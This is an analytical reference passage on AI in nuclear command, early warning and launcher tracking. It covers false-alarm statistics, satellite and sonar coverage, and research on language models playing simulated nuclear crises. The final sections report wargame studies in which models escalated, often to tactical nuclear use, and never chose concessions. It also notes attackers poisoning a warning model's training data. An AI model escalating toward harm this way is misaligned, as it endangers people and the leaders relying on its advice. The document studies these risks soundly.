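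| Use | Country | System or project | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering detections | United States | FORGE | Fielded, but only the developer mentions AI | SciTec |
| Filtering detections | China | Deep learning to recognise targets and combine radar data | In development since 2015 | Saalman |
| Predicting a missile's path | China | Air force research on hypersonic gliders | In development | Saalman |
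| Combining sensors | United States | AI that shares out tracking among American and allied radars | Proposed | Federation of American Scientists |
| Predicting launches | Unnamed government client | Rhombus Power's tracking of North Korean launches | Reportedly fielded | The New Republic |
| Summarising and advising for leaders | United States | Programs that recommend courses of action | Proposed | Saltini and colleagues |
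| Network defence | United States | Cybersecurity for NC3 | In development | Scharre and Depp |
| Network defence | China | Platform that detects cyber threats | In development, ordered in 2020 | Saalman |
| Finding ships and bases from space | China | Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 03 satellites | Fielded | Saalman |
| Maintenance | United States | Drones that inspect B-52 bombers | Reportedly fielded | Saalman |
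| Ship control and diagnostics | India | Management system for new warships, including nuclear vessels | Thought to be in development | Saalman |
| Missile production | India | Software for manufacturing Agni and Prithvi missiles | Fielded | Saalman |

Few of the fielded uses belong to early warning. The Chinese satellites search for ships and bases, not missile launches, although their images could influence a nuclear crisis. Jilin-1 reportedly identified small objects with 95% precision, but its performance in a crowded port can't be judged from that figure without knowing how many objects were in the images and of what kind. India's clearest use of AI is in factories. The head of a government missile laboratory said in 2025 that it was helping to streamline production. Saalman found that Indian officials rarely discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, so the lack of entries on Indian early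 warning may reflect secrecy as much as restraint.

Saalman had to work from open sources, and many of her entries say that a system "may" use AI or is "thought to". The survey includes China's DF-26 missile because AI pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships, not because anyone has shown that it has this ability. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the American Trident missile. The survey is most useful as a list of places to look, and counting its entries would exaggerate how much AI nuclear forces use.

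Saltini and colleagues also rely on inference. They expect a new US Navy data link to include AI because that would fit the military's stated aims, although its developer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. They consider it highly likely that the United States is integrating advanced AI into its NC3. One of their reasons is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But that work concerns research, nuclear security and the risks of the models, so it is weak evidence that a language model has any part in missile warning.

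### Predicting a launch before it happens

Warning satellites detect a missile only after it has left the ground. Prediction software looks for signs that a launch is coming, such as vehicles leaving a base, fuel deliveries or a change in radio traffic. This could give leaders days of warning instead of minutes. But before a launch there is no plume or radar track, so dual phenomenology cannot confirm the prediction. Satellite images and intercepted messages may both suggest that a missile unit is preparing to fire when it is actually conducting an exercise.

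American planners call the period before a launch "left of launch", because it lies to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memorandum between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to defend against missiles than shooting them down in flight. The term now also covers cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers, so a wrong prediction can lead to an attack on a missile that nobody was going to fire.

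Rhombus Power, an American company with a $200 million Air Force contract, sells software of this kind. In 2024 a trade publication reported that it was tracking North Korean missile launches for a government client. According to The New Republic, one of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78%, but the magazine does not report what the predictions were about or how many events the software failed to predict.

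Even a much higher percentage might mean little, because launches are rare and a program that always predicted "no launch" would usually be right. To judge launch predictions, a buyer would need to know how many launches the software predicted, how far in advance, and how often it predicted one that did not happen.

Such software could also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that they had helped defuse a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This account comes from the company that sells the software, but if it is accurate, the software helped by explaining the activity rather than predicting a launch.

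### Why nuclear uses have a lower priority

Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which centers on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Their example of nuclear work that has continued is cybersecurity for NC3. This use is easier to justify than an AI adviser for the president, because a program that flags suspicious network traffic can be wrong every day without anyone thinking a missile attack is under way. It could still do harm if it blocked a real warning message that it had misclassified as an intrusion.

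Their judgement agrees with the table, in which advice for leaders remains a proposal. A lot of AI output could still reach the people who handle a nuclear crisis because, as Shanahan points out, conventional and nuclear systems overlap. The military's nuclear-certified communications satellites, for example, carry mainly conventional traffic. A language model's summary of Russian troop movements, written for a conventional command, could make an ambiguous satellite detection look more like the start of an attack, even if the warning system itself used no AI.

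## False alarms and missed attacks when real attacks are almost unknown

A satellite detection may be a rising missile or sunlight on a cloud. Warning software can err by raising a false alarm or by dismissing a real launch. The alarm threshold that engineers set affects how often each error occurs.

Suppose the software gives every suspicious event a score. Scores average 0 for fires, reflections and other harmless events, and 5 for real launches. Within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and about 1,000 harmless events occur each year. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks applies to any detector that sometimes confuses the two groups.

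| Alarm threshold | False alarms a year | Launches missed | Launches missed by a better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 cuts false alarms from six a year to about one every four years, but the software then misses eleven times as many launches. The extra misses could matter a great deal if the attacker began by firing one or two missiles at the capital from a submarine, though they would matter little in an attack by hundreds of missiles.

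The last column is for a detector that separates the two groups more clearly, giving real launches an average score of 6. With the threshold at 3.5, it misses no more launches than the first detector did at 2.5 and raises a twenty-seventh as many false alarms. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. A better detector can reduce both, and the case for AI in early warning depends on achieving that kind of improvement.

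### What each error costs

A false alarm does little harm if it only makes an officer telephone a radar station, so American warning centres can react to weak evidence at first and require stronger evidence at each later stage. From 1977 to 1983, officers held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, the first step after a possible launch, according to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a study of accidental nuclear war. Each year they held either two threat assessment conferences or none, and there is no known case of a missile attack conference. NORAD did not count the routine display conferences as false alarms, because its staff resolved them before senior leaders had to decide anything.

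Launching missiles requires a far higher standard of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *M* the harm from failing to launch during a real attack. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false launch and a missed attack would do equal harm, leaders need to be more than 50% sure that an attack is real before launching. They need to be 91% sure if a false launch would be ten times worse, but only 9% sure if a missed attack would be ten times worse. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* similarly weighs the risk of acting against the risk of not acting.

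*M* depends partly on which forces would survive an attack. A country with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate after ignoring a true warning, so its *M* is smaller. A country that keeps its weapons and leaders in a few known places could lose both, so it might act on weaker evidence of an attack.

Waiting for better evidence also takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes the timing of a warning as a balance between the risks of a false alert and a missed one, given the lead time that response plans need. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler compare two ways of launching before incoming warheads land. Under "launch under attack", leaders wait until both satellites and radar have reported missiles. Under "launch on warning", which they define more narrowly than many writers do, a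 report from either is enough. The table gives the minutes left for a decision, with the range in brackets. Barrett and colleagues took these estimates from older work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott.

| Country under attack | Missile | Satellites and radar | One kind of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intercontinental | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 20.25 (15–25.5) |
| United States | From a nearby submarine | 0 (0–2.5) | 3.25 (0–5.5) |
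| Russia | Intercontinental | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Russia | From a nearby submarine | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

If leaders act on a warning from one kind of sensor without waiting for a second kind to confirm it, they gain about five minutes to respond to intercontinental missiles but lose a check that exposes many false alarms. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for two kinds of sensor in calm periods and accept one in a crisis, but acknowledge that analysts disagree about whether and when either country has used these methods.

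There is some evidence that American standards changed with political tension. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a positive sign from either satellites or radar could be enough. NORAD also feared sabotage and was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, so a broken satellite link might have counted as confirmation. Blair was describing Cold War procedures, and it is not publicly known whether NORAD still follows them.

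### How likely an alarm is to be true

The precision formula from the start of this reference shows how much the political situation matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm a year, which is a 1 in 365 chance of a false alarm on any given day. The table compares this system with one that raises a false alarm every ten years. All the numbers are illustrative.

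| Assumed chance of attack on a given day | One false alarm a year | One false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 alarm in about 2,800 is true | 1 alarm in about 280 is true |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 78% |

The first row might describe a calm period and the last a severe crisis. American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A daily chance of 1 in 1,000 would add up to about a 3% chance of attack over 30 days.

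The same alarm from the same sensors can therefore be almost certainly false or probably true, depending on the chance of attack assumed beforehand. An officer ignores this assumption by concluding that an alarm is 99% likely to be true because the system detects 99% of attacks. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) calls this mistake base-rate bias and discusses it in the search for extraterrestrial signals.

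NORAD's rule, as Blair described it, was a rough way of allowing for the political situation. But in the example, one sensor alarm on a day with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack would be true only 27% of the time, which hardly justifies high confidence. A matching alarm from a second, independent sensor with the same error rates would raise the figure to 99%. On a day with a one-in-a-million chance of attack, even two matching alarms would be true only 12% of the time. In practice, confirmation could be stronger, because the two sensors would have to report the same track at the same time, not merely raise alarms on the same day.

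Overestimating the chance of attack tenfold can cancel a tenfold improvement in the sensors. If leaders believe the daily chance is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think an alarm from the improved system is 78% likely to be true, when the correct figure is 27%. Leaders who would launch at anything above 50% would act on this alarm, though they would have rejected the same alarm from the older system. Each remaining false alarm could therefore be more dangerous, even though there are fewer of them.

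No sensor can measure how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Intelligence analysts can study troop movements, intercepted orders and political statements, but they must use judgement to turn these into a probability. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such figures may be "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence. Statistics on past wars do not supply the probability either. *Minimization of Attack Risk* considers a power law, a curve in which wars become rarer as they become more severe, but rejects it as a probability distribution because the area under the curve is unbounded, and probabilities must add up to one.

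### Why experience cannot prove reliability

A system must go a very long time without false alarms before its record shows that it is dependable. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* years without a false alarm, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n* a year, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

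Showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm a century would take about 300 years without a false alarm. A single false alarm during that time would lengthen the test to about 475 years. Testing several identical systems at once would take fewer years, but a country usually has only one national warning system, and that system keeps changing. Fifty years without a false alarm would rule out only rates above about one every 17 years.

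Each software update weakens the evidence further. At the planned pace of FORGE deliveries, a version might run for only six months. If it raised no false alarm in that time, that record would rule out only false-alarm rates above six a year. Experience with older versions is still evidence about the parts that engineers did not change. In a retrained neural network, those parts are hard to identify, because small changes to many internal weights can alter its response to any input.

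The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses a detection system's false-alarm rate as an example of a number that may itself be uncertain. If the true rate is somewhere between one false alarm a year and one a decade, the precision in a crisis (the share of alarms that are real attacks) could be anywhere from 27% to 78%, even if everyone agrees on the chance of attack.

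The rule of three also shows that the absence of nuclear attacks is weak evidence of how likely they are. No nuclear-armed country has attacked another with nuclear weapons in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. If the chance of such an attack had been the same every day, this record would rule out only chances above about 1 in 9,000 a day. The true chance could be a hundred or a million times lower. The chance has certainly not been constant, so the record is an even weaker guide to the next crisis.

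Barrett and colleagues faced the same shortage of cases when they estimated how likely leaders would be to launch if a false alarm reached them. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which gives an average of one-half. In calm periods they found one relevant event, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. It did not lead to a launch, so the average fell to one-third. For a crisis they had no events, so the average stayed at one-half. These numbers reflect a lack of data and are not evidence that leaders would launch a third or half of the time.

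Missed attacks are even harder to study. About 300 test launches without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that a system misses fewer than 1% of such launches. But those would be single missiles, often announced in advance and fired while every satellite was working. In a large attack, hundreds might be launched together while the attacker jammed radars, blinded satellites and broke into networks, a combination that exists only in simulations.

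Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They conclude that AI could improve warning only with synthetic data, which algorithms create to represent events that have never happened. One interviewee urged great care in making and checking such data. A simulator can produce a million attacks, but they will all reflect its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. If engineers use the same simulator for training and testing, a model can score almost perfectly and still fail against an enemy who behaves differently.

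### The case for AI

AI should be judged against the existing system, which has already produced serious false alarms. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who previously worked on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, makes this comparison in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated assessment. He gives no error rates for either, so his conclusion rests on informed judgement.

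AI could use data that people have no time to examine. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Operators previously had to use separate systems and lacked a complete view. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would find connections between satellite, radar and intelligence data that analysts might miss.

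Software can also check a warning within seconds, by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles or by looking for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Checking the equipment could be especially valuable, because several past false alarms came from technical failures. A program applies the same threshold at all hours, while a person who has watched an uneventful screen all night may miss something.

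Faster checks would help most when very little time is available. Barrett and colleagues estimate that a missile display conference takes about 3.5 minutes to settle on average. If a nearby submarine launched a missile, American leaders would have about 3.25 minutes to decide how to respond, even if they acted on a warning from only one kind of sensor. A routine false alarm could therefore take longer to resolve than leaders would have to decide. If software halved the checking time, officers could dismiss the alarm with about a minute and a half left.

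AI could save much more time before a launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. After an American spy plane photographed Soviet forces in Cuba, at least 36 hours passed before senior officials received the first report. Analysts had to wait for the film, develop it, study it and estimate missile lengths with a room-sized computer. Software that shortened this work could have given the president another day to consider his response.

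A lower chance of missing an attack might also make war less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that a first strike is more likely to succeed if the warning system misses it. An enemy who expects the system to work has less reason to strike first.

### How AI could add errors

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A model has to judge a crisis using data gathered mostly in peacetime. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of software that tracks an opponent's nuclear forces and gives too much weight to routine changes. If it passed its result to a second program that warns leaders, that program could make the mistake look like evidence of an attack. Losing contact with several sensors is also ambiguous, because either a technical fault or an attack can cause it. The Soviet alarm of 1983, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) calls the most famous near-accident related to automation,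 also began with an unusual input.

Engineers cannot check whether a model's 99% confidence in an attack is justified, because there are no real attacks to count. The training data can also inflate the figure. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. Its reports of 99% are then correct only if half of all cases are attacks. Such a report means that the evidence is 99 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event (a likelihood ratio of 99). If the chance of attack was one in a million beforehand, the report raises it to about 1 in 10,000. An officer who sees only "99%" on the screen cannot tell that the chance is this low.

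**Spoofing.** An enemy could send false data into the warning network, imitate the signals that a model associates with harmless events, or tamper with its training data. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an attacker could stage a series of false alarms so that operators hesitate when a real one comes. In the crisis example, nine extra false alarms in a year would lower the operators' estimate of the chance that an alarm is true from 27% to 3.5%. If engineers then retrained a model with these events labelled harmless, it could learn to ignore the signs of a real attack. The attacker might also offer a reassuring explanation, for instance by blaming a meteorite for a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

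Deceiving both a satellite and a radar with matching false tracks would be much harder than deceiving one of them. But an attacker who gained access to the software that combines their data might not have to deceive either sensor.

Shaw and colleagues propose that several distinct models vote on a warning, so that one model's mistake does not become an alarm. Voting helps only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and models trained on the same simulated attacks may all fail on the same real attack. If all the models had to agree before the system raised an alarm, it would also miss more attacks.

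Software that saves minutes does not necessarily give people more time to think. McDonnell and colleagues expect the United States, Russia and China all to seek an advantage by making decisions faster, which could leave each of them with less time. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion said that slow responses can help calm a confrontation, because diplomacy and other human contacts take time. Planners could also become so confident in AI analysis of satellite data that they stop waiting for radar to provide an independent check.

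Older software can also receive unfamiliar inputs, and an enemy can spoof it, so the objections do not show that AI would make warning worse overall. Whether AI makes warning better or worse depends largely on the task the model performs.

### Filtering signals and judging intentions

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI used in nuclear command systems to date as narrow, meaning that each program performs a specific task within fixed limits. Missile-warning systems have relied on fixed rules, and nuclear planners have traditionally preferred software whose logic they can follow and that always gives the same output for the same input.

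A learned signal filter loses some of that transparency, but engineers can still test most of what it does. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such a filter for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, it used an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or something else. Operators usually learn later what caused a track, so they can build up thousands of labelled examples. Engineers can then run a new version on old recordings and count its errors. These tests can show whether the filter confuses missiles with aircraft, satellites or reflections, but they do not cover a mass attack.

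A language model that judges whether an attack is under way has a much harder task. It would have to combine the tracks with troop movements, political statements and guesses about an opponent's motives. Engineers have no collection of real nuclear attacks to check its answers against. Agahi notes that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

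Ambiguous wording could also mislead a leader. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader asking an AI whether there is evidence that a nuclear attack is "likely". If the program treats "likely" as any probability above 50%, it may answer yes at 51%, and the leader may think an attack is almost certain. Asking for a percentage would remove this ambiguity, but the percentage would still depend on an assumed chance of attack that the model could not measure.

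Long suggests adding intelligence on an opponent's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols to the assessment of a possible attack. This information is relevant, but it can easily be counted twice. Suppose analysts have already raised the assumed daily chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand because enemy submarines have left port. If the software also raises its confidence in a satellite detection because of the same submarines, the final probability will be too high. Keeping the sensor result separate from the intelligence estimate would let officers see what each contributed to the final probability.

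## Effects on a nuclear crisis: exposed launchers and machine advice

A government that fears losing all its nuclear weapons in an attack may launch them on weaker evidence than one with submarines hidden at sea, because it has more to lose by waiting, as the launch formula showed.

Firing early is the most dangerous response to this fear, but the government has other options. It can disperse its launchers from their bases into the countryside, which makes them harder to hit but looks like preparation for an attack. It can delegate launch authority to officers in the field in case an attack kills the leaders, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake. It can also automate part of its retaliation or build more missiles.

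Dispersing nuclear forces can invite an attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that mobile missiles, submarines and bombers are exposed until they leave their bases. If satellites show crews preparing to leave, an opponent who believes war is coming may want to strike first. The side with the exposed forces can foresee this, so it has a reason to disperse even earlier. Satellites can create this pressure just by watching the bases, even if they cannot find dispersed launchers.

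Surveillance can also cause fear when it works poorly. An attacker would want to destroy every weapon, because one surviving missile could destroy a city. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and an attack would destroy each of them with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *q*^20, which is about one in a million if *q* is 50%, 12% if *q* is 90%, and 82% if *q* is 99%. Faced with the same surveillance system, an attacker may think *q* could be as low as 90% and have good reason not to attack, while the defender may think it could be as high as 99% and have good reason to be afraid.

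Neither side can easily find out the true figure. The attacker keeps its tracking methods secret, and Fetter and Sankaran expect defenders not to rehearse all their countermeasures in peacetime. They also describe American research, reported in 2018, on using machine learning to anticipate missile launches by North Korea and other adversaries and to help track and target the missiles in a crisis. A government that knows such a programme exists, but not how well it works, may plan as if it works well.

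### Searching for a moving launcher

Suppose a satellite records a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres per hour. If *v* is its speed and *t* the time since the sighting, it could be anywhere within a circle whose area is

area = π × (*v* × *t*)²

After 30 minutes the circle has a radius of 20 kilometres and an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 5,000 square kilometres, because doubling the delay quadruples the area.

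Roads narrow the search. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how many American nuclear warheads would be needed to cover every road that a Chinese DF-31 launcher could have reached. China had on average 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, so each one covers 5.75 kilometres of road:

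warheads = 0.17 × area / 5.75

If the road network is very dense, the attacker has to cover the whole circle, and each warhead covers about 16.5 square kilometres after allowing for overlap. The first row of the table uses Li's flight time of 14 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The other rows extend the calculation to longer delays.

| Minutes from last sighting to impact | Area (km²) | Average roads (km) | Warheads, average roads | Warheads, dense roads |
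|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 270 | 47 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 | 1,260 | 214 | 37 | 76 |
| 60 | 5,030 | 855 | 149 | 304 |

Destroying 20 launchers would take 160 to 320 warheads if the attacker knew where all of them were when it fired. By Li's count, the United States had about 3,070 warheads on its submarines and land-based missiles, enough for such an attack. Li concluded that driving around would not protect so small a force once the United States had located it. But if an hour passed between sighting and impact, the attack would take nearly all of those warheads, about 3,000, even if the launchers were driving on average roads.

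Even if an attacker tracks a launcher until the moment it fires at it, the launcher can still move while the missile is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new coordinates in flight, because an opponent might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. A ballistic warhead also cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases it, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker with excellent satellites would therefore still need either a large barrage or new types of missile.

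### What satellites can cover

More frequent coverage shortens the time since the last sighting. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* summarises Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's argument that mobile launchers are becoming easier to find. In their view, satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones watching from a distance, could track launchers in real time despite concealment. With satellites alone, a launcher could have up to 38 minutes to move before a submarine's missile arrived, made up of 24 minutes between passes and 14 minutes of missile flight. The area to search would then be about 2,000 square kilometres.

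Satellites with ordinary cameras could not keep to this schedule. They need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur about 30% of the time over land. The two also checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but continuous coverage requires many satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites could image a given area at one-metre resolution 20% to 40% of the time. Raising this to 75% would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as the large design. Matching one large satellite would take about 100 small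 ones, at $500 million to $1 billion before launch costs. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage.

A radar can also pick out moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes. This is difficult from space, because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger change. A Canadian satellite has detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres per hour. However, this method can miss a launcher that crosses the radar beam at nearly a right angle, because only motion towards or away from the radar changes the frequency. It also misses a launcher that has stopped, which the satellite would have to find in an ordinary radar image, among all the other parked vehicles.

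Buildings, hills and trees can hide the launcher too. Li calculated the lowest angle above the horizon from which a radar could see a launcher 3.1 metres high and 2.5 metres wide beside an obstacle of height *h* at a distance *d*, both in metres:

tan(angle) = (*h* − 3.1) / (2.5 + *d*)

A ten-metre building three metres from a launcher blocks a radar satellite's view of it at angles below 51 degrees. The radar design that Li studied was also blind above 70 degrees, where echoes from the ground would overwhelm it, so it could see the launcher for less than a quarter of a typical pass. On a road with trees on both sides, it would have almost no chance of seeing the launcher. Crews who know the satellites' orbits can choose such roads and travel in cloudy weather, when cameras cannot see them either.

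AI can speed up the search but cannot fill these gaps in coverage. Suppose a satellite has a clear view of the 1,260 square kilometres where the launcher might be, and the area holds 1,000 other lorries. The detector described earlier, with its 1% false-alarm probability, would leave about 11 candidates to check. Without a recent sighting, the search might cover 300,000 lorries across the country and produce about 3,000 false alarms.

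### Disguises, decoys and tunnels

Disguising launchers makes this sorting harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads.

An attacker that needs eight warheads for each launcher would need 160 to attack 20 launchers, but 800 if it could not tell them from 80 decoys. The defender can also transmit false radio signals to mislead satellites that locate launchers by their communications. According to Fetter and Sankaran, hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly simple and cheap.

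Inside a tunnel, a launcher can change places with similar vehicles out of sight. If tracking software follows the right vehicle out of a tunnel 90% of the time, it has only a 12% chance of being right about all 20 launchers after each has passed through one tunnel. A launcher that stays inside is hidden from satellites, but the tunnel's entrances are fixed, and an attacker who knows where they are could block them and trap the launcher.

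Developers may not learn how well their software handles such tricks until a war begins. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the American Patriot system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before it worked against the missiles. They had weeks of fighting to learn from, but an attempt to destroy a nuclear force would have to succeed the first time.

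### Submarines

Seawater absorbs radar waves, so a radar satellite can only look for the disturbance a submerged submarine causes at the surface. A shallow, fast submarine makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. Fetter and Sankaran say that a radar might detect these if it concentrated on one spot, but its operators would already have to know where to look. When the radar scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times coarser. A submarine travelling 100 metres down at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres per hour) makes no detectable waves, so the radar records no signal for software to analyse.

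Sound travels much further in water than light or radio waves do, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Software that could recognise a signal only a quarter as strong would then double an underwater microphone's detection range and quadruple the area it covered. Machine learning might provide some of this gain by separating a submarine's machinery noise from the sound of waves, whales and other ships, or by combining recordings from many microphones. But a submarine that made a quarter as much noise would cancel the improvement. Layers of water at different temperatures also bend sound. In addition, a navy may have few recordings of an opponent's newest submarines with which to train a model.

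A single detection of a submarine soon goes out of date, because a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres after a day. Once an opponent's ships, aircraft or submarines have found it, however, they can follow it, which they could not do with a launcher deep inside its own country. A submarine is easiest to find when it leaves port, because the search then starts from a known place. ChinaTalk's discussion with two former US officials included the worry that future AI could make the oceans transparent. That would require sensors across huge areas as well as better software.

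### The survivability debate

Lieber and Press have the stronger case when a force is small and predictable. An opponent can feasibly search for 20 launchers that use the same few roads, and models trained on years of images could learn the crews' habits. Growing numbers of cheap radar satellites may strengthen the case further. Li calculates that an attacker could destroy all 20 launchers if it knew where they were, which also counts against relying on movement alone.

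MacDonald (2023), by contrast, argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that researchers had vastly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assumed that crews would operate their missiles badly. Much of a launcher's protection comes from its crew's choices, such as driving under trees. Li recommended that China occasionally move its missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, without their nuclear warheads. If an opponent misses one of these moves, it has to find the launcher again.

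*A Stable Nuclear Future?* adds that tracking one launcher does not show that a country can find them all and strike in time. By these arguments, some launchers of a large, well-hidden force would probably survive an attack. The arguments are weaker for a small country with few roads and tunnels. The evidence is mainly calculations about sensors, because nobody can test an attack on an entire nuclear force. Li's study, now almost 20 years old, examined a proposed satellite system.

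A country may doubt that its launchers would survive an attack, even if most of them would. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable country could counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are unsure whether governments would trust these measures without also building more nuclear weapons. Surveillance can also calm a crisis by showing that a rival's missiles are still in their garages, which gives leaders less reason to assume the worst.

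### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders who fear for their nuclear forces may also ask a language model what to do. To study the advice it might give, researchers have mostly had models play leaders or choose between responses. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which models controlled invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models' responses to a simulated conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

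In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the opponent would strike first. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

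The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached four levels on this scale. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
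|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing an action with a more extreme one. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

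GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Its median highest level was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

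The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One of the two fictional leaders had a high tolerance for risk and liked dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would have used nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded restraint.

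### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

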